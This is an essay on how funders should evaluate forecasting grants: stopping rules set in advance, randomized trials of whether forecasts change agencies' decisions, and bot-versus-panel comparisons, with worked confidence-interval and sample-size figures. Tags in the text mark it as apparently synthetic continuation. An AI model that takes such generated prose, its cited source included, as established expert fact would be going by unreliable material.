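Before it makes the next grants, a funder should publish the conditions under which it would stop funding, so that neither side can change them afterwards. According to *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025), applicants could wait several months for a grant, and grantmakers didn't write up their strategy.

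The cheapest way to test Abramovitch's claim is to meet with a dozen suitable agencies before anyone makes a forecast, offer them free help, and ask which of their decisions a probability might change. If they can't name any, forecasting is a solution in search of a problem for those agencies, and the funder should stop there.

If the agencies do supply decisions, the funder should set the smallest effect that would justify the price of the service. At $0.4 million per decision informed, the programme is worth funding only if officials act on at least one high forecast in ten. Suppose 58 of 290 teams change their plans without forecasts and 61 of 290 do so with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points to a rise of about 7.6. That rules out the required ten-point rise, so the funder should end the programme.

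A service built on bots might cost only $20,000 per decision and break even if officials acted on one high forecast in 200. No affordable trial could rule out an effect that small. But the funder has many possible grants to choose from, so it can set a higher minimum, such as a five-point rise in how often officials act. A trial would need about 1,090 decisions per group to detect that rise. If the service can't reach the minimum, the money should go to a grant that can.

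Changing more decisions does not justify more funding if the new choices are worse. If precautions and losses together cost the teams with forecasts more than the control teams, the funder should stop funding the work or find out whether the forecasts or the thresholds were wrong. Rare losses make this comparison noisy, so the evaluator should also check the forecasts' calibration.

Funders can use the same trial to decide whether to keep paying human panels. Some teams, chosen at random, would get a panel's forecast and others would get a bot's. If the two forecasts change decisions equally often and are equally accurate, the panel isn't worth its cost for that use.

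Platforms need a different test because their supporters claim they improve other people's forecasts. Researchers could run the same bot on several hundred new questions and give it the platform's crowd forecast for a random half. If the bot is just as accurate without the crowd forecast, and nobody in the decision trials relied on the platform, the funder should pay at most for keeping the site online.
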